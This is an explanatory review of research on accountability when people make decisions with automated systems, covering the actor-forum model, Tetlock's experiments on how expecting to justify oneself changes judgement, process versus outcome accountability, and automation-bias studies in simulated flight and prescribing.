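# Accountability and human decisions made with automated systems

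## What does it mean to be accountable for a decision made with an automated system?

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's conduct to others, with consequences if the justification fails. The idea grew out of bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, repeats an account that traces it to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to provide a count of what they possessed. Bovens observes that the relationship has since almost reversed, and authorities now answer to citizens. Accountability is now studied in psychology and management as well as in government. People increasingly make decisions with the help of automation, meaning machines that do work a person used to do or could do, so the person who must explain a decision may have done only part of the work behind it.

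In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer opens a claim for housing support. Her screen already shows a fraud score of 87 out of 100, which a program computed by comparing the claim with thousands of earlier ones. Her office treats any score above 80 as a recommendation to suspend payment. Two deposits in the claimant's bank account look like undeclared wages, but in a letter on file, his sister writes that she lent him the money. The officer suspends the claim. A month later, her supervisor reviews the file, the claimant calls to ask why his rent money stopped, and an appeal body that can reverse the decision asks for her reasons in writing.

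Each of them is an audience, meaning a person or body to whom she owes a justification. If she had paid the claim, she would have overruled the system (decided against its recommendation) and owed the same supervisor a different justification.

### The parts of the expectation

Psychologists usually define accountability as the expectation, spoken or unspoken, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. The definition goes back to *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of research on how accountability affects social judgments and choices. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, a study of attitudes to civilian casualties in war, uses the same idea and adds that people who justify themselves poorly can face anything from a scornful stare to the loss of their livelihood or life, while a good justification can soften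 a punishment or earn a reward.

Accountability in this sense depends on what a person expects. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, use the term "felt accountability" for a person's own perception of being accountable and, following Tetlock, treat it as a state of mind. The evaluation need never happen, as long as the person thinks it might. An officer who believes that reviewers never open the files feels little accountability, even if the staff handbook requires reviews, while one who wrongly fears a review feels a great deal, and that fear can change how she thinks while she is still deciding the case.

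That expectation usually combines several things. The officer may be observed, for example by a colleague at the next desk. She is identifiable only if others can tie the decision to her personally, as they can once the case system stamps her staff number on the suspension. She is evaluated if a supervisor who knows she suspended the claim also judges the suspension, against a standard, as good or bad work. She may also have to give reasons, which evaluation alone doesn't require, since a supervisor can mark a decision without asking why she made it. Finally, the decision may have consequences for her, which may be serious or may never come.

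A person can face some parts of accountability without the others. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, cite religious confession as an everyday example of giving an account without being identifiable. In another of their examples, a student rehearsing a dissertation defence before peers has to explain herself and is identifiable, but expects little judgement. Hall and colleagues define accountability more narrowly, so being watched or even graded is not enough. Their definition requires an audience that matters to the person, an expected evaluation, the possibility of having to explain, and rewards or penalties that depend on the result.

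Separating the parts of accountability matters because researchers have often combined them unintentionally. Potter (1998), in *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality*, criticized many studies because their unaccountable participants were also anonymous. In such studies, an effect attributed to accountability may come from being identifiable.

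### The actor and the forum

Scholars of public administration start by treating accountability as a relationship rather than a state of mind. In Bovens's definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify conduct to a forum, his word for the audience. The forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He divides the encounter into stages. The officer first tells the appeal body what she did and on what grounds, then its members question her, perhaps about the sister's letter, and finally they judge. If the agency only published the program's error rates on its website, that would be transparency. Bovens considers transparency helpful but not sufficient for accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

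The two traditions are closer than their different vocabularies suggest. Bovens cites Lerner and Tetlock among the sources for his definition, and *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the rationales that AI models produce, traces the actor–forum idea to both psychology and public administration. Even so, in their introduction to *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability*, Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin describe scholars in separate disciplines who analyse accountability unaware of each other's work. In practice, a psychologist would ask the officer what she expects to have to explain, while Bovens would identify who can call her to account, by what right and with what powers.

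Writers in the second tradition disagree about what a person can face consequences for. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) sets out a synthesis by the political scientist Lindberg, in which the body receiving the account may sanction someone who fails to inform it or to explain. The paper adds that definitions conflict over whether the body may also punish someone for the content of the account. Suppose the officer admits that she saw the letter and could not be bothered to read it. On the narrow reading, she has met her obligation by explaining herself fully, but on Bovens's reading the forum has yet to judge her conduct. The broader reading fits the benefits office better, since nobody there would think that admitting carelessness settled the matter.

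Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed. Without that possibility, he argues, giving an account is a non-committal supply of information. By this test, the claimant may not count as a forum. He can demand an explanation, but his verdict has no consequences for the officer unless he can complain, appeal or go to a newspaper. If she dreads his phone call, though, he is an audience in the psychological sense, and he may influence her more than the appeal body does.

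Different audiences also ask for different information and apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The supervisor may care about the backlog, the appeal body about the legal ground for suspension, and the claimant about getting a reason he can understand. A decision that satisfies one of them may look indefensible to another.

The reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands, bears directly on automated systems. The officer suspended the claim, but a contractor built the program, a manager bought it, and somebody chose 80 as the threshold. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to cope:

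- hold the organisation as a whole to account;
- call its head, who takes the blame for everyone below;
- pick any member to answer for the collective;
- judge each individual by his or her own contribution.

He considers the last of these the most adequate morally, and it is also the one that demands most knowledge of who did what.

That list of possible culprits does not include the program. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) applies Bovens's scheme to public decisions that algorithms inform but do not make, and the actors in her account are the people who supply, adopt and use the system. She adds that explaining such a decision requires explaining both how the program reached its output and what part that output played in the human decision. The benefits officer can explain how she used the output, but she may be unable to explain how the program produced it.

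*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) presents a thought experiment in which a public servant uses software to rank job candidates. Asked why she used it, she truthfully answers that its rating seemed the fairest and most accurate method available, given her training and time. She does not know why the software ranks people as it does, and the paper concludes that she lacks meaningful control over the task she handed to it. If workplace culture and time pressure pushed her towards the software, she is not the only person morally responsible, and it becomes unclear whom to sanction for an unfair result. When the public can question only the end user, others with equally important responsibilities also avoid having to answer for their part.

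### Responsibility, liability and two kinds of sanction

Responsibility here means having a task or duty, whether or not anyone will ask for a justification. The officer becomes responsible for the claim when her manager assigns it to her. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a thesis on people working with automation, states that "a responsibility is an obligation, and accountability is a preparedness to account." One can exist without the other. An officer whose files nobody reviews still has her duty. A colleague who had no part in the case, but told her that a score of 87 is never wrong, might have to explain that remark.

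Some writers separate responsibility from accountability less clearly. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) also describes responsibility as obligations defined in advance, but treats it as a subcategory of accountability. Hall and colleagues report that accountability researchers typically do the same, and infer from this that people may be part of the audience that judges them. However, several of the writers they cite say accountability differs from responsibility because it involves an audience outside the person. Potter noticed that in experiments, "responsible" often means deciding alone instead of sharing the decision, and carries a sense of owning the result. Keeping duty and justification apart is more useful for automated work, because an organisation can easily leave a person with a duty without anyone ever asking how she carried it out.

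Liability is narrower, covering only legal responsibility that carries sanctions. If the claimant loses his flat and sues, a court might order the agency to compensate him. The officer would not owe him money, but she might still have to explain her decision to her supervisor.

Consequences can be procedural or social. Procedural sanctions are formal and imposed under rules, such as an audit finding, a reprimand, a court fine or the loss of a licence. Social sanctions are informal and come from other people as blame, disapproval or a damaged reputation. Bovens draws much the same line between formal and informal consequences, but his own example shows how easily the two overlap. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of corruption and nepotism, had to answer for her conduct in a Belgian criminal court and at the European Court of Justice. He writes that the publicity from the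 process itself ruined her public image and career. Similarly, a reprimand in the officer's personnel file is a procedural sanction that also becomes a social one when her colleagues hear of it. The distinction is still useful because an employer can rewrite a disciplinary code but has much less control over what people think of each other.

In the research literature, "procedural accountability" often means being judged on how one reached a decision, and has nothing to do with formal penalties. Potter describes how the psychologists Siegel-Jacobs and Yates used the phrase for people who expected an interview about how and why they had used the information before them. A clearer name is process accountability, as distinct from outcome accountability, which means being judged on how the decision turned out.

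Suppose the sister's letter was a forgery and the deposits really were wages. The officer, who never read the letter, got the right result by luck. A supervisor who judges by outcome would have no complaint, but one who judges by process would still fault her for not reading it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) describe this dispute in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Defenders of process accountability say that employees can control their methods but often not their results, so judging results rewards the lucky. Their opponents reply that following process rules becomes an empty ritual, and that staff who followed them will use them to excuse any failure. An officer who says that she suspended the claim because the score was above 80 is giving that kind of excuse. Patil and colleagues note that most real systems combine both kinds of accountability but emphasize one.

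### Errors with automation, and three ways of working with it

The officer must justify, among other things, how she used the score. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction despite better evidence, or without checking for any. If the loan was genuine, the suspension was a commission error, because she followed the score even though the letter was in the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. The officer would make one if the next claim scored 4 and she approved it at a glance, missing a payslip on page six that contradicted the income on page one.

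Researchers also distinguish over-reliance, accepting a system's wrong advice, from under-reliance, rejecting its correct advice. Over-reliance overlaps with automation bias but is not the same. An officer who carefully reviews the whole file and still accepts a wrong score has relied too much on the system, even though she did not skip the work. Another officer who approves every recommendation without checking it may be right nearly every time if the system is accurate, so outcome accountability would rarely reveal that she skipped the work.

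She may also have wanted to avoid blame, a motive that has little to do with fraud. If she suspends an honest claim, she can point to the score, but if she pays a dishonest one that scored 87, the mistake looks like hers alone. Blame avoidance means choosing an option because it is easier to defend, or because others will share the blame if it fails. It can push a person towards the machine's recommendation even when they doubt it.

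Accountability depends on how the work is arranged. A human-automation team is one or more people and an automated system that together produce a decision or result. Wilkins, drawing on earlier research, lists several degrees of human control within such teams. Three matter here, and the first is supervisory control, in which the system acts and a person monitors it. The program would pay and suspend claims by itself while the officer watched a list of its actions and stepped in when something looked wrong. She would chiefly have to explain why she did or did not intervene.

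The worked case involves advisory control, in which the system recommends and the person decides. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* describes this arrangement in the classroom, where software may generate a recommendation and even explain it, but the teacher still decides how to weigh it and whether to change, reject or record it. The paper argues that if the school has never settled who checks the output, teachers can answer that "the model suggested it" and may feel less answerable for the decision.

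Under interactive control, the system is more like a partner. In a single investigation, the program might request bank records while the officer interviews the claimant, with each adjusting to what the other finds. It can be hard to tell afterwards whose contribution went wrong. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, both about monitoring, and he cautioned that the effects might differ under other kinds of control.

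## How does expecting to justify oneself change human judgement?

Psychologists have often studied judgement by giving people a problem to solve alone, with no reason to care what anyone else will think of their answer. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock criticised this as a "social vacuum". Sluga makes the same criticism in *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, pointing out that people outside the laboratory often report on their decisions, defend them and hope for a favourable evaluation.

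### The decision maker as politician

In a 1985 work, Tetlock proposed thinking of the decision maker as a kind of politician. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarizes that work, the idea assumes that every society has to get people to answer for their conduct, and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Tetlock meant the idea to complement, not replace, the older view of the mind as an information processor. Hall and colleagues call the model he built on it by far the most influential foundation for research on accountability.

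Schillemans and Aleksovska tested what drives people's decisions when they face no threat of punishment. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people respond to described situations whose details vary, with 761 administrative leaders in Denmark. They concluded that extrinsic motives (outside rewards and pressures) and relational motives (the tie to whoever receives the account) together explained the decisions. Relationships therefore seem to partly influence decisions even when nobody threatens a penalty.

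In Tetlock's model, how people try to keep an audience's approval depends on what they know about that audience and whether they have already taken a position. Suppose a benefits officer has to decide a disputed claim from a paper file and then justify the decision to a new supervisor. If the officer knows that the supervisor is hard on claimants, being hard on them too can save much effort. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people adopt the position their audience already holds.

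If the supervisor is a stranger, the officer doesn't know what view to copy, so she has to imagine what a critic might say against paying the claim and against refusing it. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, and it is what people usually have in mind when they call for more accountability. But if she has already told the claimant that his claim fails, changing course would make her look weak, so she puts most of her mental effort into finding reasons why the refusal was right. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering.

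The model assumes that people are lazy thinkers by default and work harder only when they have no easier option. It also allows for mixed responses. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess at its views, shift towards that guess, still think through the objections, and end up with a complicated position somewhere in the middle.

The model was appealing because it explained results that had seemed to contradict each other. In some experiments, accountable people considered evidence more carefully, while in others they became stubborn or said what they thought their audience wanted to hear. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented, for instance, found it harder to compromise, probably because they expected those people to want toughness.

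### A test with 325 students

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tried to produce all three responses in a single experiment. They asked 325 students for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They told some students that their answers would be anonymous and go to researchers at another institution. The rest expected to justify their opinions, on tape, to another student. Some of them learned nothing about the other student's politics, while others heard that the student was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

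The researchers also had some students write down their thoughts about each issue before marking their position on a set of scales, and had others mark their position first.

Two trained coders then scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a measure of how many sides of a question people recognize and how much they connect them. An unqualified statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. A student who felt torn between disgust at certain crimes and worry about executing an innocent person scored 3. To score higher, a student had to relate such considerations to each other, for example by working out when one should outweigh the other. The table gives the averages. Complexity and attitude are both scored from 1 to 7, and a higher attitude score means a more liberal position.

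| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position marked first | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, position marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The predictions mostly held. Students who wrote down their thoughts for an unknown audience before marking a position produced the most complex thoughts of any group. Those who wrote first for a known audience shifted their stated attitudes towards its views, in either direction. Among students who had already marked a position, the accountable ones wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than the anonymous ones.

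Some results fit the theory poorly, however. The shift towards the audience's view nearly disappeared when students marked their positions before they had time to think, which would not have happened if copying the audience were an effortless reflex. Tetlock and colleagues inferred that the students had tried to see the issue as the other person would, which takes some effort. They had also expected that merely taking a position would make anyone's thinking more one-sided, but it made only the students who would have to defend their position more rigid and had no effect on the anonymous ones.

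Accountable students reported feeling more nervous than anonymous students (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and more embarrassed, but they also had more fun.

The effects are real but modest. Even the most self-critical group averaged a score of about 2, lower than the student who could not decide about executions. The students were also mostly liberal, which probably made them less willing to move towards a conservative's views. All the accountable students, including those who marked a position first, knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of having taken a stand, but does not test what happens when people learn late that they must justify themselves. Most importantly, it cannot show whether more complex thinking about the death penalty is more correct, because nobody can mark the answer right or wrong.

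### When harder thinking gives better answers

Other experiments used tasks in which researchers could identify an error. People forming an opinion tend to give too much weight to whatever they learn first, a bias called the primacy effect. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave people a legal case to judge. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that the accountable participants remembered the evidence better and showed no primacy effect. The paper also describes a 1985 experiment in which accountability reduced a related habit, taking an essay as a sign of what its author believes and overlooking the pressures on the author.

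In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), participants read real people's answers to 16 items from a personality questionnaire and predicted their answers to other items. The researchers could then check the predictions against the real answers. Accountable participants predicted more accurately, and their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The complexity of their thinking accounted for both improvements.

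In Tetlock and Kim's work, accountability reduced overconfidence, whereas making the judgement seem more important increased it. This counts against the idea that accountability works simply by making people feel that the task matters. Apparently, people who care more about an answer can also become surer of it, unless they expect someone to criticise it.

The evidence that accountability improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it makes people's confidence more realistic. In clinical prediction, human forecasts are typically less accurate than statistical ones, and people are unreasonably confident in them. Ruscio (2000) ran an experiment on clinical prediction with 112 people and found that accountability improved their confidence judgements under some task conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. One plausible reading is that expecting to explain a prediction can make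 people doubt it without teaching them which clues are predictive.

Professionals seem to respond much as students do. Utrecht University's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability* summarizes a study in which researchers adapted a classic experiment for professional regulators and gave regulators and students conflicting and incomplete information to judge. Accountability affected how long they spent on the decision, helped them recall the information accurately and was associated with an absence of recency bias, the tendency to overweight whatever one learned last. The 1983 result was similar but concerned the opposite bias, overweighting what one learned first.

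Lerner and Tetlock concluded from results like these that accountability tends to help when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience they respect. It also tends to require that they don't know the audience's views and that the audience cares about how they reach the decision.

Each condition rules out an easier way of coping with the demand for justification. People who learn of the demand only after deciding can no longer choose more carefully, and Hall and colleagues describe them as likely to turn to excuses and justifications for what they have already done. People who know the audience's view can copy it. They have little reason to prepare for objections from an audience they don't respect, and if the audience looks only at results, they can prepare for its questions without closely examining their own reasoning.

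These conditions are hard to meet. Most employees roughly know what their boss thinks, and many have already said things in meetings that they would rather not retract. A researcher in this field, quoted in Government Executive (2017), says that people must not feel pressure to justify what they previously said or did, and adds, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

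### When harder thinking gives worse answers

Accountability can worsen judgement even under favourable conditions, because it makes people use more information without making them better at telling which information is useful. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with 160 undergraduates, using a well-known weakness in human prediction called the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts make people rely less on a good clue.

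In one of the two scenarios, participants predicted the grade point average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned several useless details, such as that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month and had never dated one person for longer than two months. At least 80 per cent of the students in a pretest had rated each detail as having no predictive value. Half of the participants expected an interview about the information they had used, and the other half believed that nobody could trace their answers to them.

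The study measured how far each prediction was from 3.0, roughly the average grade. The anonymous participants' predictions for Robert were 0.58 points from the average without the useless details and only 0.32 with them, so they showed the dilution effect too. The accountable participants' predictions went from 0.62 points to 0.11, which means they almost ignored how much he studied once they had also read a few facts about sport and dating.

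In the second scenario, participants rated how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, on an 11-point scale, and the results followed the same pattern. The useless details moved the anonymous participants' ratings closer to the midpoint, from 2.35 points away to 1.45, and the accountable participants' ratings from 2.55 to 0.45.

When participants got further relevant reasons to expect an extreme result (Robert studies 31 hours and also loves his courses, say), the accountable ones made more extreme predictions than the anonymous ones. They were responding to what they took to be evidence, not just playing safe by picking a number near the middle.

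In their written thoughts, participants tried to find meaning in the useless details about Robert. One decided that his short relationships pointed to emotional instability and hence to poor grades. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality. A third concluded from his occasional tennis that he had plenty of energy and would do well. When the details were useless, participants whose thinking was more complex made more moderate predictions. When Tetlock and Boettger adjusted statistically for complexity, the extra dilution among accountable people shrank but did not disappear, so complex thinking explains only part of it.

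The participants may not have been making a mistake. Robert did not exist, so there was no true grade to check their answers against, and people don't usually mention irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation. However, the instructions warned participants that they might not find the information useful, and Tetlock and Boettger argue that a valid clue should not count for less because a worthless one appears beside it. That seems right, and it suggests that accountability is most likely to help where people tend to stop looking too early, though it can do harm where one or two facts deserve nearly all the weight.

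#### Choosing what is easy to defend

Accountability can also lead people to choose the option that is easiest to defend. Hall and colleagues describe how people who know their audience's preferences often fall back on stereotypes and default solutions. They cite research that links accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers write that accountability can make people avoid risks and options with unknown odds, without distinguishing much between good risks and bad ones.

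In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), Brown studied accountability among people whose jobs require them to answer to others. Account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the groups they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. Brown notes that this differs considerably from earlier laboratory findings. It still fits Tetlock's theory reasonably well, since he expected people to conform when they know what their audience wants to hear, and professionals usually know this about their own constituencies.

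A person who is worried about having to justify a decision has a reason to choose the option that is easier to defend, even when another option would be better.

#### Throwing good money after bad

Accountability can make it harder for people to abandon a course of action they have committed to. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which the decision makers who put the most additional resources into a failing policy were those who had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. Accountable participants also found it harder to write off what they had already spent and to admit a mistake.

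Researchers call this escalation of commitment. It is a form of defensive bolstering in which people spend more money so that they can go on claiming the original decision was sound. Forecasters can defend themselves without further spending. Tetlock and Mellers observe that they can insist a failed prediction was fundamentally right and only off on timing. The experiment should trouble anyone who designs organizations, because insecure jobs and a sceptical board increased escalation, and many people would recommend both as a cure for waste.

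#### Trading one error for another

Accountability sometimes changes people's answers without making them better or worse at the task. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, give the example of forecasters who must decide whether a country is secretly developing nuclear weapons. Most countries that are doing so look different from those that aren't, but some look alike, and any forecaster will make mistakes about those, however strong the pressure.

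Forecasters can still choose which mistakes to risk. One might raise the alarm on slight evidence, accepting many false alarms to avoid a single miss, while an equally skilled colleague waits for stronger evidence. If their superiors punish only misses, both will probably raise the alarm more often. They will then miss fewer weapons programmes but accuse more innocent countries, without becoming better at telling which countries have programmes. A fall in misses alone therefore doesn't show that accountability has improved their judgement.

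### Judging the method or the result

Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience should care about how people decide supports process accountability over outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers give several reasons to expect outcome accountability to distort judgement. People who answer for results they cannot control may follow one another's judgements, thinking that they cannot all be fired, or commit further to a bad forecast when they cannot back out of it.

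People who are judged by a score can also manipulate it. Tetlock and Mellers recount how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments to customers and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company as a whole. An analyst could do something similar by adding easy questions to the list he or she has to predict.

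Still, process accountability has its own drawbacks. Besides the risk that it becomes an empty ritual, it may lead people to put effort into looking rigorous, which leaves less attention for the problem itself. A fixed procedure can also rule out a clever method that its designers did not think of. And when people in an organization hold an unpopular view, their colleagues may call their methods deficient, in which case a record of being right is their best protection.

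Experiments originally seemed to favour process accountability over outcome accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared the two, making people accountable for process by having them expect an interview. Tetlock and Mellers cite their work as evidence that accountability can improve calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Patil and colleagues review this and other experimental research that emphasizes the benefits of process accountability, but also point out its blind spots.

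In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock found that participants who had to justify their decision process reacted quite differently to clear and narrow wins, and to clear and narrow losses. Participants who answered only for the outcome distinguished less between them. Paying attention to these differences seems a useful habit to encourage, since a narrow win is a warning about one's method that a count of wins would leave out. The finding concerns reactions, though, and doesn't show whether people then make better decisions.

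*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) explains why the results of such experiments may not apply to ordinary work. Nearly all of the experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results and adjust. The tasks were tightly structured, luck played little part, and participants did not have to adapt to clues that stopped working. The experimenters already knew the right answers and the best way to reach them.

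That last limitation may matter most. If the person checking the method knows which method works, being judged on method is like getting good instruction. In a real organization, the approved method may be out of date or wrong, and process accountability will then hold people to it. Outcome accountability at least gives them a reason to notice the problem. The 2017 paper compares performance over time under process, outcome and hybrid accountability, and presents the advantages of process accountability as depending on the kind of task.

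Sluga, too, treats the advantage of process accountability as an open question. He asks whether it leads to more accurate judgements than outcome accountability, whether the answer depends on the setting, and whether the differences that earlier researchers reported are robust or depend on conditions that nobody yet understands well. He stresses the importance of replication, and his dissertation compares the two kinds of accountability on several tasks. One task involves learning to predict from multiple clues. Three experiments use insight problems, which people solve through a sudden change in how they see the question. These problems test process accountability especially well, because a person who solves one suddenly may have no process to describe. A further experiment tests whether people adapt their strategy to the decision they face, including decisions where weighing up all the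 clues is the wrong approach.

Tetlock and Mellers describe a hybrid of process and outcome accountability used in finance, in which a firm limits the risks its staff may take with its money and rewards them for the returns they earn within those limits. An employee who makes too much money by breaking the limits can lose their job.

### How solid is the evidence?

Many experiments support the general claim that accountability affects judgement, though the term covers many different situations in this research. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review in the *Journal of Behavioral Public Administration*, summarizes 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. The most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide. This suggests that they put in more effort, but people can also spend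 extra time interpreting irrelevant details.

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) explain in a supplement how they chose the experiments for their review. They searched five databases for the words "accountability" and "experiment" and found 7,022 records, plus 344 more through earlier reviews. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they assessed 594 articles in full, rejected 373 and kept 211. These figures leave ten articles unaccounted for, too few to alter the broad picture much.

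A bigger concern is that the team searched for published work, and experiments in which accountability made no difference may be less likely to be published. If so, the 266 experiments overstate how reliably accountability has an effect. The experiments also vary widely, covering auditors assessing fraud, negotiators, consumers comparing prices, managers rating employees and police officers dealing with riots. An average across them would mean little, especially since the leading theory predicts that accountability will push judgement in opposite directions under different conditions.

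The theory's flexibility is also a weakness. Because it allows for conformity, self-criticism and stubbornness, it can explain almost any result after the fact unless researchers settle in advance which situation their participants are in. Tetlock and colleagues did so in the experiment with 325 students, which makes it stronger evidence than scattered findings explained afterwards, although some of the predictions failed.

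A small group of researchers also produced much of the early work. Hall and colleagues cite a 1998 review of the management and psychology literature that found fewer than 50 references to accountability, about half of them by five researchers and their colleagues. Tetlock wrote or co-wrote most of the classic experiments on self-critical thinking. Among the studies from other groups, the one with regulators supports his account of when accountability helps, Ruscio found no gain in accuracy, and the advertising staff in Brown's study sometimes favoured what their audience would accept over what was most accurate.

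## Does accountability make operators check automation more carefully?

People who monitor instruments with an automated aid often stop looking too early, a lapse that accountability should reduce. Their mistakes are also easy to identify because it is clear whether a gauge has entered its red zone.

Much of the research comes from psychologists who studied automation bias in simulated flight during the 1990s, in a group around Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center. They needed to know whether the automated aid itself causes errors, since anyone who watches gauges for an hour will probably miss something.

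### Errors that come with the aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. Most of their attention went to staying on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when one or more gauges went into the red. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, 100 of these events required a response.

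Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, gave a wrong instruction on six others and handled the remaining 88 correctly. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect but the map and gauges were always right, so they knew which to believe in a conflict.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
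|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed nearly two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Only one of these students followed none of the six, and 23 per cent followed all of them.

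The aid still improved the total score. The totals imply that students with the aid got about 11 more of the ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. An employer who looked only at the total would reasonably keep the aid, but might not notice that the remaining errors were of a new kind. The simulation counted every event equally, but on a real flight one missed warning could matter more than all the other events.

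On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, which was too low, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain their errors. However, those who said it allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the tasks followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and missed more events (0.44). The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may just have been describing how much they had relied on the aid. Still, if people make errors because they hand responsibility to a machine, making them answer for the result is an obvious remedy to try.

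The same errors occur outside aviation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients, with correct computer alerts, incorrect alerts or none. The students missed 38 to 47 per cent fewer prescribing errors with correct alerts, depending on the task, and 25 to 33 per cent more with incorrect ones. They also accepted more than half of the false alerts.

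### Adding a second person

Many workplaces have more than one person watching the system, which might make it more likely that somebody notices a fault. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone while the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

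The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of those events and followed 3.25 of those instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and a second was told that they must. A third group was also told that they must check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 in the second group and 3.84 in the first. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

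None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because a rule about checking the aid's instructions is little help when the aid gives none. A person has to keep scanning the instruments unprompted to catch an event the aid has missed.

The experiment with pairs did not test whether accountability to a colleague helps. The co-pilot shared the pilot's duty, nobody asked the co-pilot to judge the pilot's work, and neither expected to explain a missed gauge to the other. Skitka discusses research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In one such experiment, by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If two people each assume that the other is watching, adding the second person may not help.

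### Answering for performance

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability affects how often people make errors with an automated aid. Before a simulated flight task, they made some participants accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. They then compared these participants' error rates with those of participants who were not held accountable.

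Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that both demands reduced automation bias, and that people who faced them checked the system's recommendations more. Wilkins adds that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors, so it looks more promising than Skitka's training, which reduced only commission errors. Neither summary gives the number of participants, the error counts for each group or the size of the reduction, so we can't tell whether accountability prevented most of the errors or only a few.

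The success of these demands is somewhat surprising, because overall performance and accuracy are both results, and many psychologists expect outcome accountability to be less useful than process accountability. The task may explain why they worked. When the instruments are always right and luck plays little part, checking them is the surest way to get a good result, so a person judged on results has good reason to check.

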